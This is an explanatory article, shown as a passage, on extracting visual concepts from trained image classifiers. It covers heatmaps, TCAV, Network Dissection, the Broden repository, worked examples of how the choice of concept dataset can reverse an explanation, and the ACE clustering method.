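# Extracting Class-Specific Visual Concepts from a Trained CNN Without an External Concept Repository

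## Background: image classifiers, their internal features and visual concepts

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network used mainly for images. As an image classifier, it takes in a photograph and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as wolf, fox or shovel. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors on labelled photographs, and nobody writes down a rule for recognising a wolf. The trained network can be very accurate even when its owners cannot explain a particular answer. Concept-based explanation, one response to this problem, describes a network's decisions in terms of visual patterns that people can name, such as ears, stripes or water. It aims to establish which of these patterns the network relies on for each class.

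What a classifier relies on can matter even when its prediction is correct. Kamakshi and Krishnan (2023), in *Explainable Image Classification*, describe a bird classifier that may identify pelicans by the water in the background. This helps on a dataset where pelicans appear with water, but not when a pelican is on dry land.

### From an image to a prediction

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each. A convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products, so the result is large wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. Most networks then replace negative results with zero. The next layer applies its own filters to this output. Early layers respond to edges and contours, while later layers respond to object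 parts.

Such a layer outputs a feature map, a grid of height H and width W with D numbers at each position, one per filter. The map has size H × W × D. The D numbers at one position form an activation vector, and the values of one filter across the grid form a channel. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN often used in research on explanation. It takes a crop of 224 × 224 pixels, and its successive stages shrink the grid to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions a side. The last feature map is 7 × 7 × 2048, so it contains 49 activation vectors of 2,048 numbers each.

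Global average pooling then discards position: it averages each channel over the 49 positions and leaves a single vector of 2,048 numbers. A final linear layer holds one weight per channel for every class. For each class it multiplies the pooled numbers by the weights and adds them up (usually with a constant), which gives the class score, or logit. A logit can be any number at all. The softmax function turns the logits s into probabilities that add up to one:

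p(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(j)), summing over all classes j.

With two classes and logits of 10 for wolf and 9 for fox, softmax gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Logits of 15 and 14 give the same probabilities because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

It helps to cut the network in two and write it as f(g(x)). Here x is the image, g is everything up to some chosen layer and produces the features, and f is the rest and turns features into class scores. If the cut comes after ResNet-50's last feature map, g contains all the convolutions and f only the pooling and the linear layer. (The letters vary from paper to paper, and some authors use f for the whole network.)

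### What a heatmap leaves out

The best-known explanations of image classifiers are heatmaps, also called saliency or attribution maps, which colour the pixels that mattered most for a prediction. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, gave a simple recipe for networks that end in global average pooling. Let A(k, i, j) be the activation of channel k at grid position (i, j), and w(c, k) the weight of that channel for class c. Ignoring constants, the class score is

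S(c) = Σₖ w(c, k) Σᵢⱼ A(k, i, j) = Σᵢⱼ M(c, i, j), where M(c, i, j) = Σₖ w(c, k) A(k, i, j).

Reordering the sums leaves the score unchanged, but M now gives each position's share of it. The heatmap is M enlarged to the size of the photograph. For one picture of a domed building, the heatmap for "dome" covered the round upper part, and the heatmap for "palace" covered the flat part below.

This formula adds thousands of channels into one number at every position. A bright spot on an animal's head means that the activations there raised the score, but the sum doesn't show which ones.

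Suppose a network labels a photograph of a fox as a wolf, and the heatmap for "wolf" highlights the head and shoulders. The heatmap is the same whether the network responded to the ears or to the colour of the fur in poor light. *MACE* (Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a concept extractor, shows a similar real case. The network correctly classified a photograph of a wolf, with fox as its second choice. Several standard heatmap methods produced nearly identical maps for the two classes, each highlighting almost the whole animal. The paper's own method found only one pattern in the photograph that counted in favour of fox, the legs.

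*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports the same problem in bird classification, where heatmaps tend to land on the head or upper body whatever the species. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) examines a ResNet-50 that labelled an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. A heatmap did not explain the error, but the paper's concept method traced it to two patterns, "dirt" and "ski pants", the latter typical of people who clear snow with shovels. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) examines an image of an ox that a network misclassified as a dalmatian, and attributes more than half of the dalmatian logit to a "spotted" concept.

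These examples are all hand-picked illustrations from papers promoting an alternative, so they show that the problem occurs but give little evidence of how often. Location is also sometimes enough. When a heatmap highlights the water around the pelican, the reader can learn most of what there is to know from it. Another limit is that each heatmap covers only one picture. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, point out that anyone who wants to know how much ears matter for the class "cat" must inspect the maps one by one and form an impression.

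### Concepts as regions and as directions

A person sees a concept as a recurring kind of image region, such as the ears in a few dozen fox photographs. The network represents it as a direction in activation space, the D-dimensional space in which every activation vector is a point. Kim and colleagues named this direction a concept activation vector (CAV), also called a concept vector.

A toy case with three channels shows how activations relate to a concept. Suppose the concept vector for "fox ear" is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The activations might be (5, 5, 0) at a position on the ear and (0, 0, 9) at a position in the snow. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results measures how much of the concept is present: 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 on the ear, and 0 in the snow. Doing this at all 49 positions of a ResNet-50 feature map gives a 7 × 7 concept map, which can be enlarged and laid over the photograph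 as a heatmap for ears only. A concept is a direction and need not be a single channel, as the ear here combines two. Some methods represent a concept as a subspace, which contains several directions.

A concept at a given place in an image can affect the scores of different classes differently. Spots on an ox, for example, raise the score for dalmatian and may lower the score for ox. A concept's relevance to a class is the number that measures this effect, and it can be negative.

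A class-specific concept is a concept extracted for one output class, usually from images of that class. For example, "fox ear" and "wolf ear" have separate vectors. A shared concept instead has a single "ear" vector, extracted from images of many classes, whose relevance differs by class.

### Explaining a finished network, or building one that explains itself

A post-hoc method explains a trained network without changing its weights or architecture. The alternative is to build the explanation into the network's design, for instance by making every prediction pass through a layer of named concepts. Kumar and colleagues object that this requires retraining from scratch, which doesn't help someone whose network is already in use. Kumar and Ahuja add in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that such networks often classify less well because their design restricts what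 they can compute.

A built-in explanation still needs to be checked against the network, although Kumar and Ahuja hold that it doesn't. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats "inherently interpretable" as a claim that has to be proved. The paper is about language processing, but its argument also applies to images. Its example is attention, a component that many researchers thought showed a network's reasoning until later experiments cast doubt on that view. Post-hoc methods more clearly need this check, since their explanations are separate from the network and can be wrong about it.

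### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the network computes. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A plausible explanation can be completely unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a language model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the explanations that look sensible and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on a model's forecast of reoffending.

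People can easily accept an image concept because it looks right, even if the network does not rely on it. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) compares two extraction methods on a ResNet-34 network that recognises rabbits. CRAFT ranks "head" as the most important concept, while the paper's own method ranks "fur (body)" first. Most people would probably have guessed the head, but that guess comes from how people recognise rabbits and is no evidence about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

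Kumar and Ahuja offer a definition that does without human judges. Take the explanation E(x) of an image and feed it to a surrogate s, a simple function that predicts the network's output from the explanation alone. Then measure the discrepancy d between prediction and output, and add it up over all possible inputs:

∫ d( f(g(x)), s(E(x)) ) dx.

An explanation method is completely faithful if the surrogate reproduces the network's output on every input. Hardly any method will do this, because an explanation short enough to read must leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, calls measuring that degree an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

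### Matching the features and matching the predictions

Many extraction methods include a reconstruction test, which rebuilds the network's features from the extracted concepts alone and compares them with the originals. Papers often do not distinguish between matching the features g(x) and matching the predictions that f makes from them.

A small example shows how much these can differ. Suppose there are two features, and f multiplies the first by 10 to get the wolf logit and the second by 10 to get the fox logit. The original features are (1.0, 0.9), so the logits are 10 and 9, and the network assigns wolf a probability of 0.73.

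| Features | Squared error | Logits (wolf, fox) | Probability of wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1.0, 0.9) | – | 10, 9 | 0.73 |
| Copy A (0.9, 1.0) | 0.02 | 9, 10 | 0.27 |
| Copy B (1.5, 1.4) | 0.50 | 15, 14 | 0.73 |

Copy A is very close to the original but reverses the decision. Copy B has 25 times the squared error of Copy A but leaves the probabilities unchanged, even though both of its logits are off by 5. An error matters when it lies in a direction to which f is sensitive. Bhusal and colleagues show that if f is linear and the copy differs from the original by a small error δ, the logits differ by the weight matrix times δ, and large weights can make that difference large however small δ is.

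Matching predictions alone is not enough either, since a surrogate might compute the same probabilities in a different way. Kumar and colleagues therefore train their extractor with a squared error on the features and a second penalty on the predictions.

That second penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution Q departs from another, P:

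KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) ln( P(c) / Q(c) ).

Suppose the network gives wolf a probability of 0.9 and fox 0.1 (P), and the copy gives each 0.5 (Q). Then KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. Swapping P and Q gives 0.511, so the order matters. Dive into Deep Learning's *Information Theory* explains that the divergence is never negative, is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that P allows. In the table, copy A has a divergence of 0.46 from the original and copy B has zero.

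Papers even differ in the order of the two predictions. Bhusal and colleagues put the network's prediction first, so the penalty is largest when the copy gives a near-zero probability to a class that the network gives a high one. Kumar and colleagues put the copy's prediction first, so the penalty is largest when the copy gives a high probability to a class that the network gives a near-zero one.

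### The images behind the explanation

The integral in Kumar and Ahuja's definition runs over all possible inputs. In practice, researchers average over a collection of images, and the result depends on the collection. The natural reference point is the training distribution, meaning the kinds of images the network was trained on and how often each kind occurred. For ResNet-50, the standard training set is ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. If 90% of the wolves in a training set stand in snow and only half of those in another collection do, the two distributions differ even though both contain wolves with and without snow. The divergence between them on this one feature is again 0.368. Any such difference between the training distribution and the images used to build an explanation is a distribution gap.

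Concept vectors are exposed to this gap because somebody has to choose the images that define them. Kim and colleagues saw this freedom as an advantage, since users could define a concept with any images they liked, whether or not the network had trained on them. In some experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. Other researchers used large collections that already had concept labels. But a direction computed from one set of images may not be the direction that matters on another, and a fixed list of labels may lack the pattern the network uses. Anyone extracting "ear" or "snow" from a classifier must therefore first decide whether to take examples from an outside collection or from the network's own training images.

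## Explaining a CNN with an external concept repository, and how the data can mislead

Training photographs for a classifier usually carry a class label and little else. ImageNet labels a photograph as a wolf, for example, but its class labels don't show where the ears are. Early concept methods therefore relied on a repository, an external image collection with concept labels that researchers use to explain a network trained on other data. Papers often call it a probe dataset. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) call these methods "concept detection" in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. The user names a concept and supplies labelled examples, and the method looks for something inside the trained network that responds to that concept.

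### Network Dissection and the Broden repository

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) investigated which individual channels of a CNN, which they call units, respond to which nameable concepts. They needed a dataset with labels for a wide range of concepts, so they merged five existing ones: ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset. The merged dataset, called Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), covers scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours.

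Most Broden labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer paper on the method, reports 1,197 labels in total. The number of images per label varies widely, averaging 38 for scenes, 491 for objects and 59,250 for colours.

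For a unit k, the method works as follows.

1. Run every Broden image x through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the whole collection.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the label masks and keep the pixels that reach T. This gives a binary mask M(k, x).
4. Compare that mask with the label mask L(c, x) of every concept c, using intersection over union (IoU):

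IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |M(k, x) ∩ L(c, x)| / Σₓ |M(k, x) ∪ L(c, x)|.

The sums run over the images that have at least one label of the same category as c. If the unit's mask covers 100 pixels, the "lamp" mask covers 300, and they share 60, the IoU is 60/340, or 0.18. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept when the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they label the unit with the one that has the highest IoU.

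Paid raters checked these labels by looking at 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted and deciding whether a phrase described most of them. The network was AlexNet, an early CNN, trained to recognise scenes. In its last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden's colours and textures fit only a minority of the simple patterns there. These percentages exclude units that people could not name consistently (62 of the 256 in the last layer), so they probably overstate the method's accuracy a little.

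Single channels seem to be a sensible place to look for concepts. When Bau and colleagues mixed the 256 channels of the last layer with a random rotation, which preserves all the information in them, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

The scores depend on Broden as well as on the unit. The threshold T picks out the top 0.5% of positions in whatever images the collection holds, so every unit gets a mask, even one whose preferred pattern never appears there. The mask's size also limits the score. If a concept covers 5% of the collection, even a perfect detector can score at most 0.5/5 = 0.1. For a concept that covers 0.01%, the maximum is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which is below the cut-off. (These figures are approximate, because the sums skip some images.) The same unit can therefore gain or lose a label just because a concept is more or less common in the repository.

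### TCAV: from a concept vector to a class

Network Dissection gives a unit a name but leaves open whether the unit matters to any class. Kim and colleagues addressed that with Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The method needs images that show the concept, a set of random images and photographs of the class. For stripes and zebras, the steps are:

1. Pass the striped and random images through the network up to a chosen layer and collect the features g(x). In a convolutional layer, flatten each H × W × D feature map into one long vector.
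2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept vector v.
3. For each zebra photograph, compute how fast the zebra logit changes as the features move slightly along v. This is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇f(g(x)) · v, where f gives the zebra logit.
4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

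If the logit rises along v in 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9, regardless of how large each rise is.

Any two sets of images will produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the second step, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" failed this test, although it had scored high for zebras.

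Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance the random images cause in the vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images. TCAV scores can stay noisy at larger N, because a very small change in v can change the sign of S(x) for a photograph where S(x) is at zero.

None of this protects against a bad set of concept images, because the same images are used in every repetition. If they all mislead in the same way, the scores will be consistently wrong and will pass the test. The main validation experiment by Kim and colleagues doesn't cover this case either. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Accuracy on photographs without captions showed roughly whether each network relied on the object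 or the caption, and the TCAV scores followed it closely. But the concept examples came from the same pictures. The object concepts used ordinary class photographs, and the text concepts used pictures with every pixel outside the caption shuffled, so the experiment supports TCAV where the repository and the training data are nearly the same.

### Interpretable Basis Decomposition

Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), from 2018, starts from the class and breaks its score into concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, describe it as a greedy procedure that builds up a set of concept vectors and writes each prediction as a weighted sum of them plus a residual. In a network that ends with a linear layer, let w be the weights for "bathroom". The decomposition is then

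w = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + r,

where v₁ might stand for "toilet" and v₂ for "shower", the numbers s say how much of each to use, and r is whatever the chosen concepts leave over. Multiplying both sides by an image's pooled features splits the bathroom score into a toilet part, a shower part and so on. The candidates are the 660 Broden objects and parts with at least ten examples. A large residual is a useful warning that these labels don't account for the class.

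### Three ways a repository can mislead

All these methods assume that a concept in the repository affects the network the same way it did in the training photographs. This assumption may fail for several reasons, which need different remedies.

The repository's images may look different from the network's training images. Its "striped" pictures might be close-ups of fabric, when the network learned stripes from distant animals. The concept's position in the image also matters, because TCAV flattens the feature map and gives every grid position its own entries in v. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) fitted vectors to synthetic images with stripes only on the left, and the resulting vectors represented "stripes on the left". They found the same problem in real skin photographs with black borders, where flipping the images at random before fitting made the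 "dark borders" vector more accurate.

Concepts may also co-occur differently. If most striped things in the repository stand on grass, the linear classifier can separate the two sets better by using the grass as well, and v will point partly towards grass. In a mild case, Kim and colleagues fitted a vector for "CEO" to ImageNet pictures and used it to sort photographs of stripes. The three most CEO-like photographs all showed pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the example pictures.

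A missing label is harder to deal with, because handling the existing images more carefully won't supply it. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept absent from Broden. *CoSy* (2024), on evaluating textual explanations of neurons, lists the same restriction, along with the need for pixel-level masks. The unit may still get a label, since some other concept can pass the cut-off. Network Dissection returned "crosswalk" in one case where a person had written "horizontal lines". That mistake is harmless, but Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a worse one, in which a network detects pneumonia in chest X-rays and a neuron labelled "lung opacity" actually responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. If the repository has no label for such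 markings, no method that chooses from its list can label this neuron correctly.

### A worked example with two repositories

A small calculation shows how differences in appearance and co-occurrence can reverse an explanation. Suppose a layer has two features, one that responds to stripes and one that responds to grass, and we want to know whether stripes raise the score for the class "necktie".

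Suppose the features within each group of images (with stripes and without) are normally distributed and vary independently with a standard deviation of one, so that they have an identity covariance. The best linear probe then points along the difference between the two group means. Some methods, including Visual-TCAV, use that difference directly, whatever the covariance.

Repository A consists of fabric close-ups. Its striped images score 2 higher than the others on the stripe feature and the same on grass, so the difference is (2, 0). Repository B consists of animals outdoors. The stripes are smaller in the frame and the striped animals tend to stand on grass, so the difference is (1, 2).

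A common check on a concept vector is its AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher along the vector than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In this example, the AUC of each vector on its own repository is Φ(‖d‖/√2), where ‖d‖ is the length of the difference and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| | Repository A | Repository B |
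|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (2, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Length | 2 | 2.24 |
| AUC on its own images | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| AUC on the other repository's images | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Concept vector, scaled to length 1 | (1, 0) | (0.45, 0.89) |
| Effect on the class score, gradient (1, −1) | +1 | −0.45 |
| TCAV score | 1 | 0 |

Each vector looks good on its own images. The cosine between them is (2 × 1 + 0 × 2)/(2 × 2.24) = 0.45, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

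Suppose stripes raise the necktie score and grass lowers it by the same amount, so the gradient is (1, −1). The necktie score then rises along A's vector and falls along B's. If the gradient is the same for every necktie photograph, as it is when only pooling and a linear layer follow, the TCAV score is 1 with A's vector and 0 with B's.

Someone using repository B would conclude that stripes count against neckties, and the higher AUC of B's vector would seem to support this. In this toy case A is right, because its vector isolates the stripe feature, but in a real network nobody can tell this by looking at the axes. Only the fourth row of the table, where each vector is tested on the other repository's images, shows any sign of the problem.

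A cosine of 0.45 between the two vectors does not by itself show that their TCAV scores differ. If the gradient were (1, 1), moving along either vector would raise the score, and both TCAV scores would be 1.

### Changing the repository under a real network

Broden combines datasets that can also be used separately. In 2023, Ramaswamy and colleagues used two of them to explain a ResNet18 that classifies photographs into the 365 scene types of the Places365 dataset. They explained the same network once with the ADE20k part of Broden (19,733 images) and once with the Pascal part (10,103 images).

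They began with a simple baseline, a logistic regression that predicts the network's output from the human concept labels alone. For a hockey arena, the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For a corn field, they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, and tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal. But "bed" came first for bedrooms with both repositories, and so did "windowpane" for bow windows.

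They then ran Network Dissection on 123 neurons, and 60 of them received very different labels from the two repositories. These are some of the neurons the paper lists, with their IoU scores:

| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
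| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |

Of the five neurons, only 9 and 435 have related labels, and neuron 257 barely passed the 0.04 cut-off with ADE20k.

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors learned from ADE20k with those learned from Pascal for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two datasets combined. The vectors separated their concepts well, with a mean AUC of 0.92 in ADE20k and 0.88 in Pascal, but the two vectors for the same concept were, on average, nearly perpendicular. Their mean cosine similarity was 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table, either of which corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees. The cosine was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock."

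Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is a difference in distribution. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. But switching repositories changes the look of the images, the co-occurrences, the available labels and the number of examples at once, so the experiment can't separate these causes. Both repositories are also external to Places365. Their disagreement shows that the explanation depends on which repository is used, but it doesn't show how far either explanation is from what the network learned. Ramaswamy and colleagues also point out that they tested each method in a single setting.

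Another reply to these results is that a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Neuron 239 might detect both pool tables and horses, with each repository revealing only one of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the label from the other dataset usually had an IoU below 0.04. This is evidence against the reply but doesn't rule it out, because of the ceiling on IoU. If horses covered less than about 0.02% of ADE20k, no unit could reach 0.04 for "horse" there, however strongly it responded to them.

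The other reply concerns the vectors. A layer has hundreds or thousands of features, and many different directions can separate the same concept from everything else. Even one repository can produce conflicting vectors. Suppose the stripe and grass features in repository A have a correlation of 0.8 within each group, and the group means are unchanged. The best probe now points along (1, −0.8), because subtracting some of the grass feature cancels noise they share. The difference of means still points along (1, 0). With a gradient of (0.5, 1), the probe gives a negative effect (0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3) and the difference of means gives a positive one (0.5).

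Wenkmann and Garreau mention a family of "pattern-based" vectors designed with this in mind, which are meant to point in the direction that best tracks how strongly a concept is present. So a cosine of 0.08 means the two vectors are not interchangeable, but we can't tell from it which one is wrong or whether their TCAV scores would disagree.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

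The same paper, which also tested how many concepts people can use, raises a doubt about the labels. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network recognises beds and infers the bedroom from them, which would be odd if beds were harder to recognise than bedrooms.

Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear predictor for each Broden concept, using features from a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They scored the predictors by normalised average precision, which measures how well a predictor ranks the right images first and corrects for how common each label is. The median was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for the Places365 scene classes. The gap was wider on a dataset of bird species, with 2.3% for concepts such as body parts and colours and 65.9% for the species.

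For each of ten randomly chosen scene classes, at least one of the five most important IBD concepts was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

The comparison favours the classes, because the network learned its scenes from a very large dataset and could adjust all its weights to do so. The concept predictors were linear models on fixed features, often with few examples to learn from, so a low score for "bathtub" may partly reflect a shortage of bathtub examples. Using features from a network trained on Places365 made no significant difference. The network could also respond to white enamel without being able to tell a bathtub from a sink. In that case, "bathtub" only roughly describes a pattern that Broden has no label for. Ramaswamy and colleagues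 conclude only that being easy to learn is necessary, but not sufficient, for a concept to be a correct explanation.

### Later tests

Several later papers have examined parts of the 2023 result. To measure chance variation, Yan and colleagues resampled a repository 100 times, ran the labelling method on each version and counted how often a neuron of a ResNet-50 kept its label. Network Dissection's labels were more stable than those of CLIP-Dissect, a newer method that gets its labels from a model trained on images and text.

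They also derived limits on how far a score can be off by chance. For a simplified IoU based only on whether a concept and a neuron are active anywhere in an image, the margin is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of images in which at least one of them is active and δ is the accepted risk of error. At a 5% risk, the margin is 0.19 for n = 50, much larger than a cut-off of 0.04, and 0.02 for n = 5,000. This is a worst-case bound, but it shows that a score for a rare label can be weak evidence.

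Their guarantees assume that the repository is a random sample from the relevant distribution, which is false when the repository differs from the training data. The guarantee for the resampling method also assumes that the right concept is on the list. If either assumption fails, a neuron can keep the same label through every resample even though the label is wrong.

Nicolson and colleagues found that even the negative set, the images used as examples without the concept, can change what a vector means. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and took clinical concepts such as "irregular streaks" from a second, expert-labelled dataset. With random skin images as the negative set, the vectors were only 50–65% accurate. Using images that experts had marked as lacking the concept raised this to 60–75%, but vectors with opposite meanings then became each other's closest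 match. For example, "regular vascular structures" was most similar to "irregular vascular structures", probably because the two shared a negative set.

The TCAV scores from these vectors looked reasonable because irregular features scored high for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of medical vectors gives meaningful scores, which makes this a good example of a plausible explanation with no evidence that it is faithful.

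Their paper also shows that TCAV scores can contradict each other between layers even when the images are the same. In a network trained on synthetic shapes, vectors for "cross" were more than 93% accurate in every layer tested, but the score was positive in one layer and negative in the next.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) test co-occurrence most directly in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a CNN on photographs of skin lesions and then prepared nine sets of images for explaining it. In each set they inserted a picture of a microscope lens into some of the melanoma images, so that the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94 across the sets. The lens never appeared in the training images, so the network couldn't have learned to rely on it, and the lens's correct importance was zero in all nine sets.

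The lens's importance under a linear probe increased with the correlation, up to 12% of the total shared among 18 concepts and classes. The scores from two kinds of concept vector rose and fell but stayed high throughout. In a second test, Rane and colleagues used a network that did rely on the lens and varied how often the lens appeared with an added timestamp, which the network had never seen. One of the vector scores for the timestamp varied between 0.5% and 11% from one image set to the next. The network was fixed in each test, so these changes can only have come from the images used to explain it.

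ICON, the paper's proposed method, considers all the concepts and the class label together. It assigns each one a share of the variation in a layer's features, and assigns any overlap between two of them to the stronger one. Both artefacts stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The overlap rule is a convention meant to avoid false alarms, but it could also hide a weak concept that the network uses alongside a stronger one.

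The same problem isn't limited to image artefacts. For a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan, the linear probe ranked employment status above every concept except age. Employment is related to age, but a separate statistical test found no clear sign that the prediction depended on employment once age and the other leading concepts were taken into account.

ICON also measures how much of the network's prediction the listed concepts leave unexplained. In the brain-scan network, 30 concepts and age left about 22% of the variation in the final prediction unexplained. A concept may be missing from the list, or the network may represent some of the listed concepts in a way that a linear method can't capture. Rane and colleagues don't yet separate these two possibilities, and the unexplained share doesn't identify what the missing concept might be.

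### How far a better repository helps

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a repository whose distribution is close to that of the training data. This is sound advice for differences in appearance and co-occurrence, but they admit it is hard to follow because few large collections have concept labels. For a scene or object classifier, the realistic choice is often Broden or part of it.

A user who has only an imperfect repository can still test each concept vector on a second collection, as in the fourth row of the table for repositories A and B. The user can also redraw the negative images and see whether the vector changes. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) redraws them ten times per concept and compares the resulting vectors by cosine similarity. It also tests how well vectors work when the images come from a different distribution.

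Concepts can be confounded even when the concept images closely match the training distribution, because concepts also co-occur in the training data. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on synthetic images in which only triangles could be red. The concept "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour, so it is unlikely to have used red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had become similar, so the score for "red" reflected the effect of "triangle".

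Missing labels are a stronger reason to give up the repository than a mismatch with the training distribution, because a closer match doesn't help if nobody labeled the pattern the network uses. The training images themselves are the closest possible match, but they normally have no concept labels. Methods that use them, beginning with ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations), therefore have to find recurring patterns first and leave the naming until afterwards.

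## Finding concepts by cutting up and clustering training images

ACE, introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), starts with a class instead of a concept. It cuts photographs of one class into pieces, groups the pieces that produce similar activations in the network, and treats each group as a concept.

### How ACE works

Ghorbani and colleagues explained 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes recognised by Inception-V3, a widely used CNN. For each class, the steps are:

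1. Take 50 training photographs of the class.
2. Divide each photograph into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A fast algorithm called SLIC does this three times, aiming for 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
3. Put each segment on a grey background and resize it to the network's input size.
4. Pass it through the network and record the activations in a late layer.
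5. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the clusters settle.
6. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre and discard the rest.
7. Drop the clusters that are rare in the class.
8. Score each remaining cluster with TCAV, using its segments as the concept images.

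Step 7 keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the photographs, if they come from more than a quarter and outnumber the photographs, or if there are more than twice as many segments as photographs. With 50 photographs, the last two rules require more than 50 and more than 100 segments, so they must refer to cluster sizes before the cut to 40. The rules are meant to remove coincidental clusters. A lawn in one picture of a police van can produce many similar segments, but it has little to do with police vans, whereas asphalt appears in almost every picture.

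These filters remove most of the segments. Segmenting 50 photographs three times each produces about 7,250 segments, and 25 clusters of 40 hold at most 1,000 of them, or 14%.

Some of the results are concepts that a person using TCAV might not have thought to test. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training photographs of the class and found a jersey in 48. For carousels, the lights mattered more than the seats.

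ACE also returns near-duplicates, such as separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea, all with similarly high scores. The network may represent these surfaces differently, or the clustering may have split one concept into three.

### Testing the clusters on people and on the network

In the first human test, about 30 people picked the odd one out of sets of six images. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for hand-labelled concepts from Broden, with 15 questions of each kind. In the second, 30 people compared four segments from one cluster with four random segments from the same class, and chose the cluster as more meaningful 95.6% of the time.

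They then described it in one word, and on average 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

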